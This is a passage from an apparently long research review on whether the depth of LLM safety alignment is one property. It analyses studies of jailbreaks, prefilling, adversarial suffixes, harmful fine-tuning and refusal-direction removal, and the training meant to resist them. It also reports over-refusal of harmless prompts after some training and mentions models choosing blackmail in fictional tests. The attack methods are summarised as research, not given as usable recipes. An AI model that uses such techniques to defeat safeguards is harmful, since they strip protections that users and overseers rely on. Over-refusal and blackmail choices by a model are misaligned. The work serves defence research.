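If X is the centred table, the first component is the unit vector w that maximises ‖Xw‖². The share of component k is λₖ / Σλ, where the λs are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Che and colleagues also multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. This score is the loss of biology knowledge minus the loss of general ability, divided by the largest possible loss of biology knowledge. The original model scores zero and perfect unlearning scores one, so checkpoints that had unlearned very little had little weight in the analysis.

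If there are only two attacks, and their results vary equally across models with a positive correlation r, the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variation, or 90% if r is 0.8. But two uncorrelated attacks can produce an even higher figure. If one attack's gains have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and the other's 3, the first component is the first attack alone, and it explains 15²/(15² + 3²), or 96%. A high percentage can therefore mean that the attacks' results are correlated, or that one attack's results vary much more than the rest. Che and colleagues centred their columns but did not rescale them, so both could contribute to their result.

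Three components explained 89% of the variation. With 65 independent models and 11 unrelated, equally variable attacks, three components would explain a little over 40%, so the results have some structure. The first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. This may partly reflect scale, since those two attacks produced by far the largest gains.

Pairwise correlations between prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated less closely, both with prompt attacks and with one another. The two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning correlated less with each other than prompt attacks did with attacks on activations. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning clustered with the prompt attacks that use no gradients. Since harmless fine-tuning changes the weights, the attacks don't divide into those that change the input and those that change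 the weights. The content of the fine-tuning data may matter more.

In a talk on these results, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) took the three components as some evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. In the paper's appendix, however, Che and colleagues interpret the weaker correlations as suggesting that tampering and prompt attacks work through different mechanisms. Each interpretation fits part of the pattern, but neither follows from PCA, because a component only summarizes the scores.

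The table has three components, which looks more like a shared part plus specific parts than a single property. Results from a large group of attacks mostly agree, while adversarial fine-tuning seems to measure something else. If depth were one property, a single component should dominate, every attack should have a weight of the same sign on it, and the remaining variation should look like noise.

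### How many independent cases there are

Even the shared part could come partly from how the measure works. A checkpoint from early in training that still scores 60% can gain only about 10 points before it reaches the original model's 70%, whatever the attack. One that scores 25% can gain 45 points. All 11 attacks would therefore tend to show small gains on the first checkpoint and could show large ones on the second, even if they worked in unrelated ways. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the first checkpoint would still have a score of about 0.22 (0.10/0.45) if it had lost no general ability.

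Eight checkpoints from one training run also provide much less independent evidence than eight separate models would. Che and colleagues say that their points are not independent, and they decline to treat their p-values as formal tests. If only the eight methods count as independent cases, the comparison with chance changes considerably. In a table of eight independent models and 11 unrelated, equally variable attacks, three components would explain about three-quarters of the variation. The observed 89% is still higher, but differences in scale between the attacks could alone explain the gap.

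All 65 models also share a base, and the base affects which jailbreaks succeed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each of 75 small base models the same safety training, changing only the order of the training examples. They recorded how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. After a correction for sampling noise, the failure rates of two models with the same base correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the bases came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed.

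These correlations are across prompts, not across models. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the particular base model for 32% and the order of safety training for 19%. Che's checkpoints went through different unlearning methods and probably differ more than Chang's pairs do. But all 65 started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the components cannot show what its pretraining contributed to its weaknesses. They describe how eight ways of editing one model differ, and a sample of unrelated models could have a quite different structure.

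### A bound that does not rank

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could show how a model would fare against prompt attacks that an evaluator has not thought of. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. They then tried a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors at the institute knew what the attack was. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

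Casper described fine-tuning results as a conservative estimate of vulnerability to prompts, useful even for closed models whose users have no access to the weights. But the paper's own benchmark suggests that these results don't show which models are most vulnerable to prompts. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best checkpoint on the biology questions and its score for conversation quality, which was 7.8 out of 10 for the original model.

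| Unlearning method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Conversation quality (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
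| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

In all eight rows, the best tampering attack did better than the best prompt attack, by between 7 and 40 points, so the tampering result was an upper bound on the prompt result. But the two columns rank the methods differently, with a Spearman's rho of about -0.16. Gradient difference, for example, looks like the strongest method against prompts and the second weakest against tampering. Eight cases are too few to establish that the rankings are unrelated.

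An attack that recovers nearly everything from nearly every model exceeds the weaker attacks everywhere but leaves few differences to rank. For example, an attack that returned every model to 70% accuracy would bound any attack that recovered less, but it would rank all the models equal. Adversarial fine-tuning comes fairly close to this, since a single gradient step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The bound is also only an observed regularity, and a new attack can break it, as the institute's attack did on five models.

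Success under prompt attacks correlated better with success under other tampering attacks: the embedding-space attack, the activation attack, pruning and harmless fine-tuning. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning were still clearly related to it. An evaluator working from these data would therefore use adversarial fine-tuning for a cautious estimate and something like pruning to rank models.

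Che and colleagues next fitted regressions that predict the success of the best prompt attack on a model from its results under a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method left out when fitting it. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the best result from 0.77 to 0.83. The main text reports these figures as correlations, but the appendix plots the comparison in R², the share of variation explained. The gain is modest on either reading. Some of it may come from the search itself, because Che and colleagues compared the best combination of prompt attacks with the best combination of any attacks. The second set of combinations includes the first, so its best result could not be lower.

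Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks work on average, so any predictive value they add applies to the worst case. They also generalized poorly to a separate biology evaluation from the UK institute. After Che and colleagues removed the part of each model's result on that evaluation that its WMDP-Bio accuracy predicted, success under most tampering attacks was only weakly related to the remainder. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

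### The same attacks on refusal

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what safety researchers mean by depth. Che and colleagues measured how much each attack raised the rate of harmful answers in nine publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight refuse harmful requests, most of them with extra training to make refusal harder to break. One of these eight was trained to refuse even after a harmful opening. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything.

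Three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack had a positive weight on the first. We would expect this if some models were more vulnerable than others to every attack, so it appears to support a general factor better than the unlearning results do. But nine models allow at most eight components, because subtracting each attack's average makes its column sum to zero, so the first eight models' values determine the ninth. In a table that small, three components would explain a little over 70% of the variation even if the attacks were unrelated and equally variable. The uncensored model could also push all the weights in the same direction. It complies before any attack and has little room to get worse, so its increase could be small in every column.

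Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks in this experiment, which they attributed to the small sample. Fine-tuning still did better than the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models, all except the uncensored one. They also ran Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The success of tampering attacks correlated well with Cascade's but tended not to exceed it. This was the reverse of the unlearning experiment, where adversarial fine-tuning tended to exceed the success of other attacks but did not correlate well with it.

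Nine models are too few to give much weight to either the correlation with Cascade or the lack of correlation elsewhere. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that two of the safety benchmarks they audited had a rank correlation of -0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

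### Models from different developers

There appears to be no published factor analysis of jailbreak and tampering results across unrelated models, but the data for one are starting to appear. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests safety under fine-tuning and other tampering, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 jailbreaks on 10 models, all scored by a single judge. The jailbreak results are mixed evidence for a general factor. Three of the models were weak against almost every attack, with average attack success rates of 71% to 79%, as a general factor would predict. But success varied enormously between attacks even on newer and stronger models, some of which resisted most attacks but failed badly against one or two.

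The nearest thing to the missing analysis covers ordinary safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models from many developers on eight of them. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty together. The probability that model m responds safely to item j is

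P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The equation assumes a single ability per test. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the same assumption in order to shorten benchmarks, which is reasonable for that purpose but can't show that different benchmarks measure the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore estimated eight abilities for each model, one per benchmark, and ran a factor analysis on them.

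A single factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation, while three factors fitted well and explained 77%. The first of the three, called refusal strictness, covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Stricter models do better on the benchmarks but worse on that test. The second factor covers truthfulness and is almost unrelated to the first. The third, contextual harm, correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

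Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. One version of the procedure kept three factors and another kept two, and they accept that they can't tell from their data which is right. The benchmarks include no fine-tuning, prefilling or changes to activations, so the result isn't direct evidence about depth. It does show that safety scores can split into more than one dimension in a large and varied sample, even before anyone tampers with the models.

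A shared label is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models from 31 families ranked on benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. They used 48 benchmarks, after dropping four on which the models hardly differed and four that were sensitive to answer formatting. Rankings agreed consistently within capability concepts such as reasoning and knowledge. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, the correlations ranged widely, and many were near or below zero.

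Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so general ability could explain all of the agreement on capability. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for a general ability factor. They note that safety tests may agree weakly because the concepts they measure have several dimensions, rather than because the tests are badly made.

A shared scoring format also predicted the correlation between benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues recoded format as whether a language model did the judging, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Campbell and Fiske warned about this method effect, which can also occur in tables of attack results.

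### Capability as a confounder

General capability can make safety tests agree for reasons unrelated to safety training, and a lack of it can make a model look safe. After training with TAR, the only method in Che's benchmark that seems to resist tampering, the model's conversation quality had dropped from 7.8 to 1.2. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised its biology accuracy by more than 10 points, but a model that can barely write fluently is unlikely to reveal much biology. Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for this reason. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in web agents, which resist attacks largely through "security by incompetence". Of the 40 benchmarks in that survey, 24 measure only safety and so cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything.

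Partial correlation is the usual way to adjust for capability. If two tests correlate with each other at r₁₂, and with capability at r₁ and r₂, the correlation that remains once the linear effect of capability is gone is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If resistance to prefilling and resistance to fine-tuning correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at 0.7, their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. Capability then accounts for nearly all of the agreement between them.

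Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version of this to audit four benchmarks for AI agents, on up to 22 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can judge if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the output of its tools, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The fourth covered too few models to be much use. They measured capability by averaging scores on two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA.

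The three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge's measure of recognising harmless records. Incompetence could explain part of its AgentHarm result, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the model was one of the weakest on GPQA. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors, though 18 models are too few to rule out a common factor.

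Capability had no consistent relation to safety. On R-Judge, the relation depended on the scoring rule. MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. Across 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (capability correlated with safety at -0.44), but the correlation weakened to -0.16 when the sample was enlarged to 40. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated with capability at 0.08 across 21 models and at 0.34 across 41. A researcher comparing depth tests would therefore have to measure capability's effect on each test, rather than assume that it inflates every correlation.

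One association remained after controlling for capability. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to three standard jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97, calculated by resampling developers because models from one company are not independent. They treat the result as convergent evidence rather than a sign of general safety, because both tests score compliance with harmful requests and both used OpenAI models as judges. Changing the AgentHarm judge, which also meant scoring refusals instead of task completion, lowered the correlation only to 0.67. Neither test changes the model's weights or activations, so the result supports a link between two kinds of harmful compliance but does not show whether either predicts resistance to tampering.

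## Whether training against one attack protects against the others

Scores on different safety tests can correlate across models because some developers train separately against every attack. Training one model against one attack and running all the tests before and after avoids this problem, because the developer, pretraining data and model size stay the same.

If depth is one property, all the scores should improve together, unless the training only prepares the model for one test. By the equation for test scores, training that raises a model's depth by ΔD should also raise its resistance on test j by aⱼΔD, where aⱼ is how strongly the test reflects depth. The ratio between the improvements on two tests, aⱼ/aₖ, should therefore be the same whatever kind of training produced the extra depth. Attack success rates (ASRs) cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the ratio will not hold exactly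 near those limits. But if training almost eliminates success under one attack and leaves another highly effective, the claim that depth is a single property is hard to defend.

However, training may make the model more likely to refuse any request, which could improve all the scores even if depth doesn't exist. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison model with the same amount of ordinary safety training, and a check that the trained model still answers harmless requests.

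### Deepening Llama 2

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat with what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r that breaks in abruptly. The training minimises

α · E[−log π(r | x, h≤ₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where π is the probability the model assigns, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's own answer to it. The first term teaches the model to refuse after a harmful start, and the second keeps its ordinary behaviour in place. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. Half of the time k was zero, which makes the example a plain refusal, and otherwise they drew it evenly from 1 to 100. They used only 256 harmful requests, none of them from the test sets.

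The training moved the model's probabilities further from the base model's at later tokens, as intended, and reduced its general usefulness only slightly. With five prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Since the training included such prefixes, these results mainly confirm that it worked.

The results for adversarial suffixes and changed decoding are more informative, because the training included neither attack. With suffixes, the ASR fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. With changed decoding, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on that test's second set of requests.

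Deepening protects against suffixes less than the shared-shortcut account would suggest. Suppose a suffix only gets the model to open affirmatively, and the attack then succeeds if the model continues. Deepening made the model about 15 times less likely to continue after five harmful tokens. If suffixes still produced the opening as often, their ASR on HEx-PHI should have fallen by a similar factor, to about 2.4%. It fell less, possibly because the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes and so may also suppress the recovery. Qi and colleagues also searched for new suffixes for each model and averaged the three most successful of ten searches, which favours the attack.

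They then fine-tuned the original and deepened models on the same data. The table gives the ASR after this fine-tuning. In the last two columns, the learning rate rose gradually to its full value over the first ten steps.

| Fine-tuning data | Original (%) | Deepened (%) | Original, gradual start (%) | Deepened, gradual start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 | 89.4 | 51.5 |
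| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 | 44.8 | 37.0 |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, phrase present | 90.9 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that deepening helps most with harmless data. The first two columns support this, since the deepened model loses almost nothing on the dialogue summaries but still answers more than half of the harmful requests after training on harmful answers. With a gradual start, however, the original model also loses little on harmless data, so most of the deepened model's advantage there depended on training without one. The gap after training on 100 harmful answers is similar under both schedules, at 34 points without a gradual start and 38 with one. That makes it stronger evidence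 of transfer, although a model with an ASR of 51.5% is still unsafe.

Another comparison suggests that resistance to fine-tuning depends more on the opening tokens than on later ones. With Qi's tight constraint on the first five tokens, the ASR after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6% for the original model and 5.2% for the deepened one, so deepening added no protection. Deepening did help with the obedient-persona data, where the ASR was 8.1% for the original model and 3.0% for the deepened one, but Qi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from combining deepening with the constraint.

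### Longer prefixes, later positions and lower-ranked tokens

Lyu and colleagues tested whether recovery training protects a model when harmful text appears later in the answer. They further trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi's safety data. The first copy was trained on plain refusals, and the second on refusals that follow a 50-token harmful prefix. For the third, they inserted a 50-token harmful span into a refusal and trained the model to refuse after it. They tried 32 random positions for each span and used the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing harmfully. The table gives the resulting ASRs, averaged over three runs.

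| Further training | 25-token prefix (%) | 100-token prefix (%) | 25-token insertion (%) | 100-token insertion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Harmful prefixes | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Harmful insertions | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training on prefixes gave considerable protection against insertions, but much less than training on insertions did. The protection from training on insertions carried over almost completely to prefixes, because a prefix is an insertion at the start. On Gemma-2-9B, however, training on insertions worked somewhat less well against prefixes than training on prefixes did, with ASRs of 14% to 29% compared with 7% to 23%.

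Protection also weakened within a single test as the prefix got longer. The prefix-trained Llama's ASR was more than five times as high with a 100-token prefix, which is twice as long as those in its training, as with a 25-token prefix. Qi's deepened model was trained on prefixes of up to 100 tokens, but the published test used no more than 40, so its low scores don't show how it would respond to prefixes longer than any in its training.

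*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports a more serious failure. The paper combines prefilling with a decoding method that can choose less probable tokens from the model's top 20 instead of following the probabilities. Models with recovery training still gave harmful answers under this test.

Suppose, for example, that after a harmful prefix the model gives 97% probability to a token that starts a refusal and 2% to one that continues the harmful answer. Ordinary sampling will nearly always produce the refusal, and the training loss is already close to its minimum. But the harmful token still ranks second, so a decoder that skips the top-ranked token can select it every time. The paper therefore proposes training the model to match the ranking of tokens as well as their probabilities, by limiting the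 model's attention to the harmful prefix. Under the new attack, this improved the average score on StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer is, by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models.

Recovery training seemed to protect well against changed decoding in Qi's test, but not in this one. The two tests belong to the same family but measure different things. In the newer test, someone selects tokens one at a time and so does part of the writing. It therefore measures what harmful text can still be drawn out of the model, which may be far more than the model would write by itself. That matters for open-weight models, whose users control the decoding, and much less for a hosted model with fixed settings.

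### Training against changes inside the model

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained models against a different kind of disturbance. In four models that almost always refused direct requests, removing a single refusal direction from the activations raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 92%. Six jailbreaks that change only the prompt also weakened the models' activation along this direction. Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open, because the failure of one part disables the whole safeguard.

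Their remedy is to build in spare parts. They find a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find another direction in the retrained model, remove both, and train again, for ten rounds in all. Removing several directions at once extends the formula for one:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is an activation vector, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The training examples include no prefilled answers. However, Coalson and Hong used held-out jailbreak prompts to choose among the ten resulting versions of each model, so the prompt attacks were not entirely new to the procedure.

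Across five models and six prompt attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Under prefilling, the average fell less, from 49.6% to 21.7%, and results differed widely between models. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5% for every prefix length from 5 to 25 tokens. Llama-3-8B looked shallowest under prefilling, with an ASR of 83.5% to 87.5%, but deepest under prompt attacks, where its average of 0.5% was the lowest of the five.

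Coalson and Hong also ran the prompt attacks on models with recovery training like Qi's. This training cut the average attack success rate from 10.9% to 2.2% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma-2-9B. One attack, which scrambles the request, succeeded 82.0% of the time both before and after the training. This attack reduced the trained model's activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored the direction during generation, the success rate dropped to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%. The trained model evidently still relied on a single direction to refuse requests.

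Coalson and Hong ran the prefilling test only on the original models and the fail-closed ones, so we can't tell whether recovery training deepened Gemma-2-9B's alignment without making the model safer against prompts, or failed to deepen it at all. Lyu and colleagues got prefix training to work on the same model with different settings.

Two models can also perform similarly under prompt attacks but very differently under repeated attempts. After recovery training, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B had average attack success rates of 2.2% and 2.6% under the six prompt attacks. When Coalson and Hong tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the rates were 58% and 12%.

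Xie and colleagues, who remove the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, report that their method cut ASR by about 95% across six attacks and four model families. They also put 20 to 25 harmful tokens before some of the training refusals, so good prefilling results afterwards do not count as transfer. Coalson and Hong ran a better test of transfer by removing two different refusal directions from models trained this way. They computed the first from average activations, as the training does, and found the second by optimisation. On Gemma-2-2B, removing the first gave an ASR of zero and removing the second gave 22.0%. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 16.0% and 37.5%. All four were above 90% before the training, so protection against removing the first direction carried over only partly to the second.

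In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training starts to change the later tokens but doesn't finish, because the learning signal weakens along the answer. They look for tokens that the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does. Most turn out to be punctuation, formatting and common words, with few that are openly harmful. In a first experiment they left the weights alone and changed only the decoding, as Any-Depth Alignment also does. If z is the raw score that a model gives such a token, the corrected score is

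z_aligned − α(z_base − z_aligned) = (1 + α)z_aligned − αz_base

This method amplifies whatever difference the safety training had already made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of attacks that prefill four tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%.

The correction would do nothing where the two models agreed exactly, so its success suggests that safety training had affected at least the tokens just after the prefix, though too weakly to change the outcome. A prefilling score also looks less like a fixed property of the weights, since the same weights scored 47.5% with one decoder and 0.2% with another. Bach and colleagues then trained models to suppress these tokens directly, and report that this reduced ASR by 48% to 98% on Llama and Qwen models.

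### Training against long conversations

*ShallowDefend* trains against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages so that no single message looks dangerous. The model writes an assessment of the user's intent, commits to complying or refusing, and then replies. In one version, the reward checks only whether the final decision fits what is known about the conversation, such as whether it is harmful. This training raised the average share of safe answers on five multi-turn test sets from 66.3% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.8% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with giving each model the same instructions without the training.

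Although the two models gained about equally, they responded differently to a prefilling test. The researchers forced each model to write that it would refuse, then prefilled the first k tokens of a harmful reply. With short prefixes, the trained Llama was much safer than the untrained version, but this advantage shrank gradually as the prefixes got longer. Training made Qwen3 only slightly safer on this test, and with longer prefixes the trained and untrained versions were about equally unsafe. The difference might arise because Qwen3 reasons before it answers and this Llama model does not, but comparing two models isn't enough to show that.

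A sampling test was less revealing because the models rarely gave harmful answers even before the training, which left little room for improvement. The researchers drew 12 answers at varied settings for each of 104 harmful requests. The untrained models gave a harmful answer to at most 9% of the requests in any of the 12 attempts, and the trained models almost never complied.

### Which protection carried over

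The table lists the main cases in which researchers tested a model with an attack it had not been trained against. The "before" figures come from the model before the extra training, except for Lyu and colleagues, whose figure comes from the model after further training on plain refusals.

| Trained against | Tested with | Model | ASR before and after (%) | Did protection transfer? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
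| Prefixes | Adversarial suffixes | Llama-2-7B | 36.5 → 18.4 | Partly | Qi and colleagues |
| Prefixes | Changed decoding | Llama-2-7B | 54.9 → 11.3 | Mostly | Qi and colleagues |
| Prefixes | Harmful fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B | 88.9 → 55.2 | Partly | Qi and colleagues |
| Prefixes | 50-token insertions | Llama-2-7B | 80.4 → 22.3 | Mostly | Lyu and colleagues |
| Insertions | 50-token prefixes | Llama-2-7B | 80.4 → 11.0 | Mostly | Lyu and colleagues |
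| Prefixes | Prefilling with lower-ranked tokens | Open models | Attack still works | Poorly | *Matching Ranks Over Probability* |
| Prefixes | Six prompt attacks | Llama-3-8B | 10.9 → 2.2 | Mostly | Coalson and Hong |
| Prefixes | Six prompt attacks | Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 → 39.6 | Hardly | Coalson and Hong |
| Loss of refusal directions | Prefilling | Gemma-2-9B | At most 5.5 after | Mostly | Coalson and Hong |
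| Loss of refusal directions | Prefilling | Llama-3-8B | 83.5–87.5 after | Poorly | Coalson and Hong |
| Loss of one refusal direction, and prefixes | Loss of a different direction | Gemma-2-2B | 93.0 → 22.0 | Mostly | Coalson and Hong |
| Multi-turn attacks | Prefilling after a refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | Large gain with short prefixes | Partly | *ShallowDefend* |
| Multi-turn attacks | Prefilling after a refusal | Qwen3-8B | Slight gain | Hardly | *ShallowDefend* |

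If the tests measured independent properties, we would not expect this much transfer. A defender of depth can therefore reply that the tests share a component, even if each also measures something of its own. The best support for this reply is Qi's experiment, in which training on a few hundred recovery examples changed the results of three tests that the training did not include, one of which altered the model's weights.

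But a shared component should affect the tests in roughly constant proportions, and it doesn't. Fail-closed training cut the average ASR under prompt attacks by about 90% on Gemma-2-9B and 95% on Llama-3-8B, but the two trained models differed by nearly 80 points under prefilling. Gemma's improvement may have been mostly in the shared component and Llama's mostly in something specific to prompt attacks. In that case, the score under prompt attacks reflects depth in one model and something else in the other, so it can't be used to compare their depth.

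A narrower shared component fits the results better, and it may be the model's ability to stop after it has begun to comply. Prefilling, suffixes and changed decoding all depend partly on whether the model can do this. Recovery training teaches this ability, so it should help against all three. Fail-closed training can protect against prompt attacks without teaching it, by preventing the model from starting to comply, which may be a separate ability. The fail-closed Llama-3-8B looks like a real case of Model A in the two-stage example, which almost never begins to comply but rarely stops once it has.

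### Whether any extra safety training would do as well

Qi's deepened model went through ten more rounds of its safety data than the original, and half of the safety examples were plain refusals, so any extra safety training might have improved its scores. Qi and colleagues did not train a comparison model on plain refusals alone. Lyu and colleagues did, and prefilling attacks still succeeded against it 75% to 84% of the time. When the training included harmful prefixes, the attacks succeeded 4% to 21% of the time, which shows that the prefixes were responsible for the protection against prefilling.

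For the other tests, the question is still open. Lyu and colleagues found that training on insertions cut the ASR of adversarial suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, but they compared the trained model with the original Llama, not with the one trained on plain refusals. Qi's results for suffixes, decoding and fine-tuning lack the same comparison. This matters because the case for a shared component rests mostly on these results.

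There is also some evidence that recovery training makes models more likely to refuse in general. Coalson and Hong tested their models on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After recovery training, Llama-3-8B answered 26% of them, down from 98%, and Gemma-2-2B answered 40%, also down from 98%. Both had become much more resistant to prompt attacks. Gemma-2-9B, which had hardly become more resistant, still answered all 50. This is what one would expect if much of the protection came from refusing more requests of every kind. Qwen2.5-14B fits the pattern less well, because it answered 98% of the harmless prompts after the training even though its average ASR fell from 28.5% to 9.0%. Adversarial suffixes still succeeded against it 43% of the time.

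But a model can resist prompt attacks without this reluctance. On Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent model, Xie's method lowered the average ASR from 46.0% to 0.7%, but the model then answered only 38% of harmless prompts, down from 94%. Fail-closed training lowered the ASR to 1.9%, and the model answered every harmless prompt.

Reluctance to answer does not guarantee protection either. Coalson and Hong also tested a Llama-2-7B model trained against embedding-space attacks. It answered 20% of the harmless prompts, compared with 72% for the original, and adversarial suffixes worked on it about a third as often. But the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, rose from 11% to 31%.

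## Whether internal representations agree with behaviour

If alignment depth is one property, measures of a model's activations should agree with measures of its behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, fail-closed training spread refusal over several directions in the activations, which makes the safety training look sturdy. But the model still answered harmfully more than 80% of the time after a prefilled opening, which suggests the training is shallow. Whether internal and behavioural measures agree depends partly on which internal measure is used. Researchers use at least three and often treat them as interchangeable.

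### Three internal measures

Probe accuracy is how well a probe separates harmful from harmless cases. For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

P(harmful | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

where σ is the logistic function and the tester fits w and b to labelled examples. Testers often summarize the result as the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A high score shows that the activations contain information about harm. It doesn't show that this information affects the answer.

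Concentration is how much refusal depends on one direction or a few components:

C = ASR after removal − ASR before removal

A high value is a sign that refusal is fragile, because it fails without the part the tester removed. A low value is ambiguous, because refusal may rest on several parts or the tester may have removed the wrong one. Coalson and Hong showed that the second can happen when they found that removing a direction found by optimisation weakened refusal more than removing one computed from averages.

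Disturbance size is the smallest change to the activations that breaks refusal:

R = min ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖, over every δ for which the model answers harmfully when h + δ replaces h

An embedding-space attack searches for such a δ in the input vectors. A high R would mean that refusal survives large changes at that layer, but not that it survives a prefix or a clever prompt. The search may not find the smallest δ that works, so it gives only an upper limit on R, and a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is.

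A toy model shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose its activations have two coordinates, with harmful requests producing (10, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0). The model refuses whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1. A probe that reads only the first coordinate separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Setting the second coordinate to zero stops the model refusing, and so does reducing it by 1, about a tenth of the vector's length. If the model refused whenever the first coordinate exceeded 1, the probe would score the same, but stopping refusal would take a change of 9 instead of 1.

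### The single refusal direction

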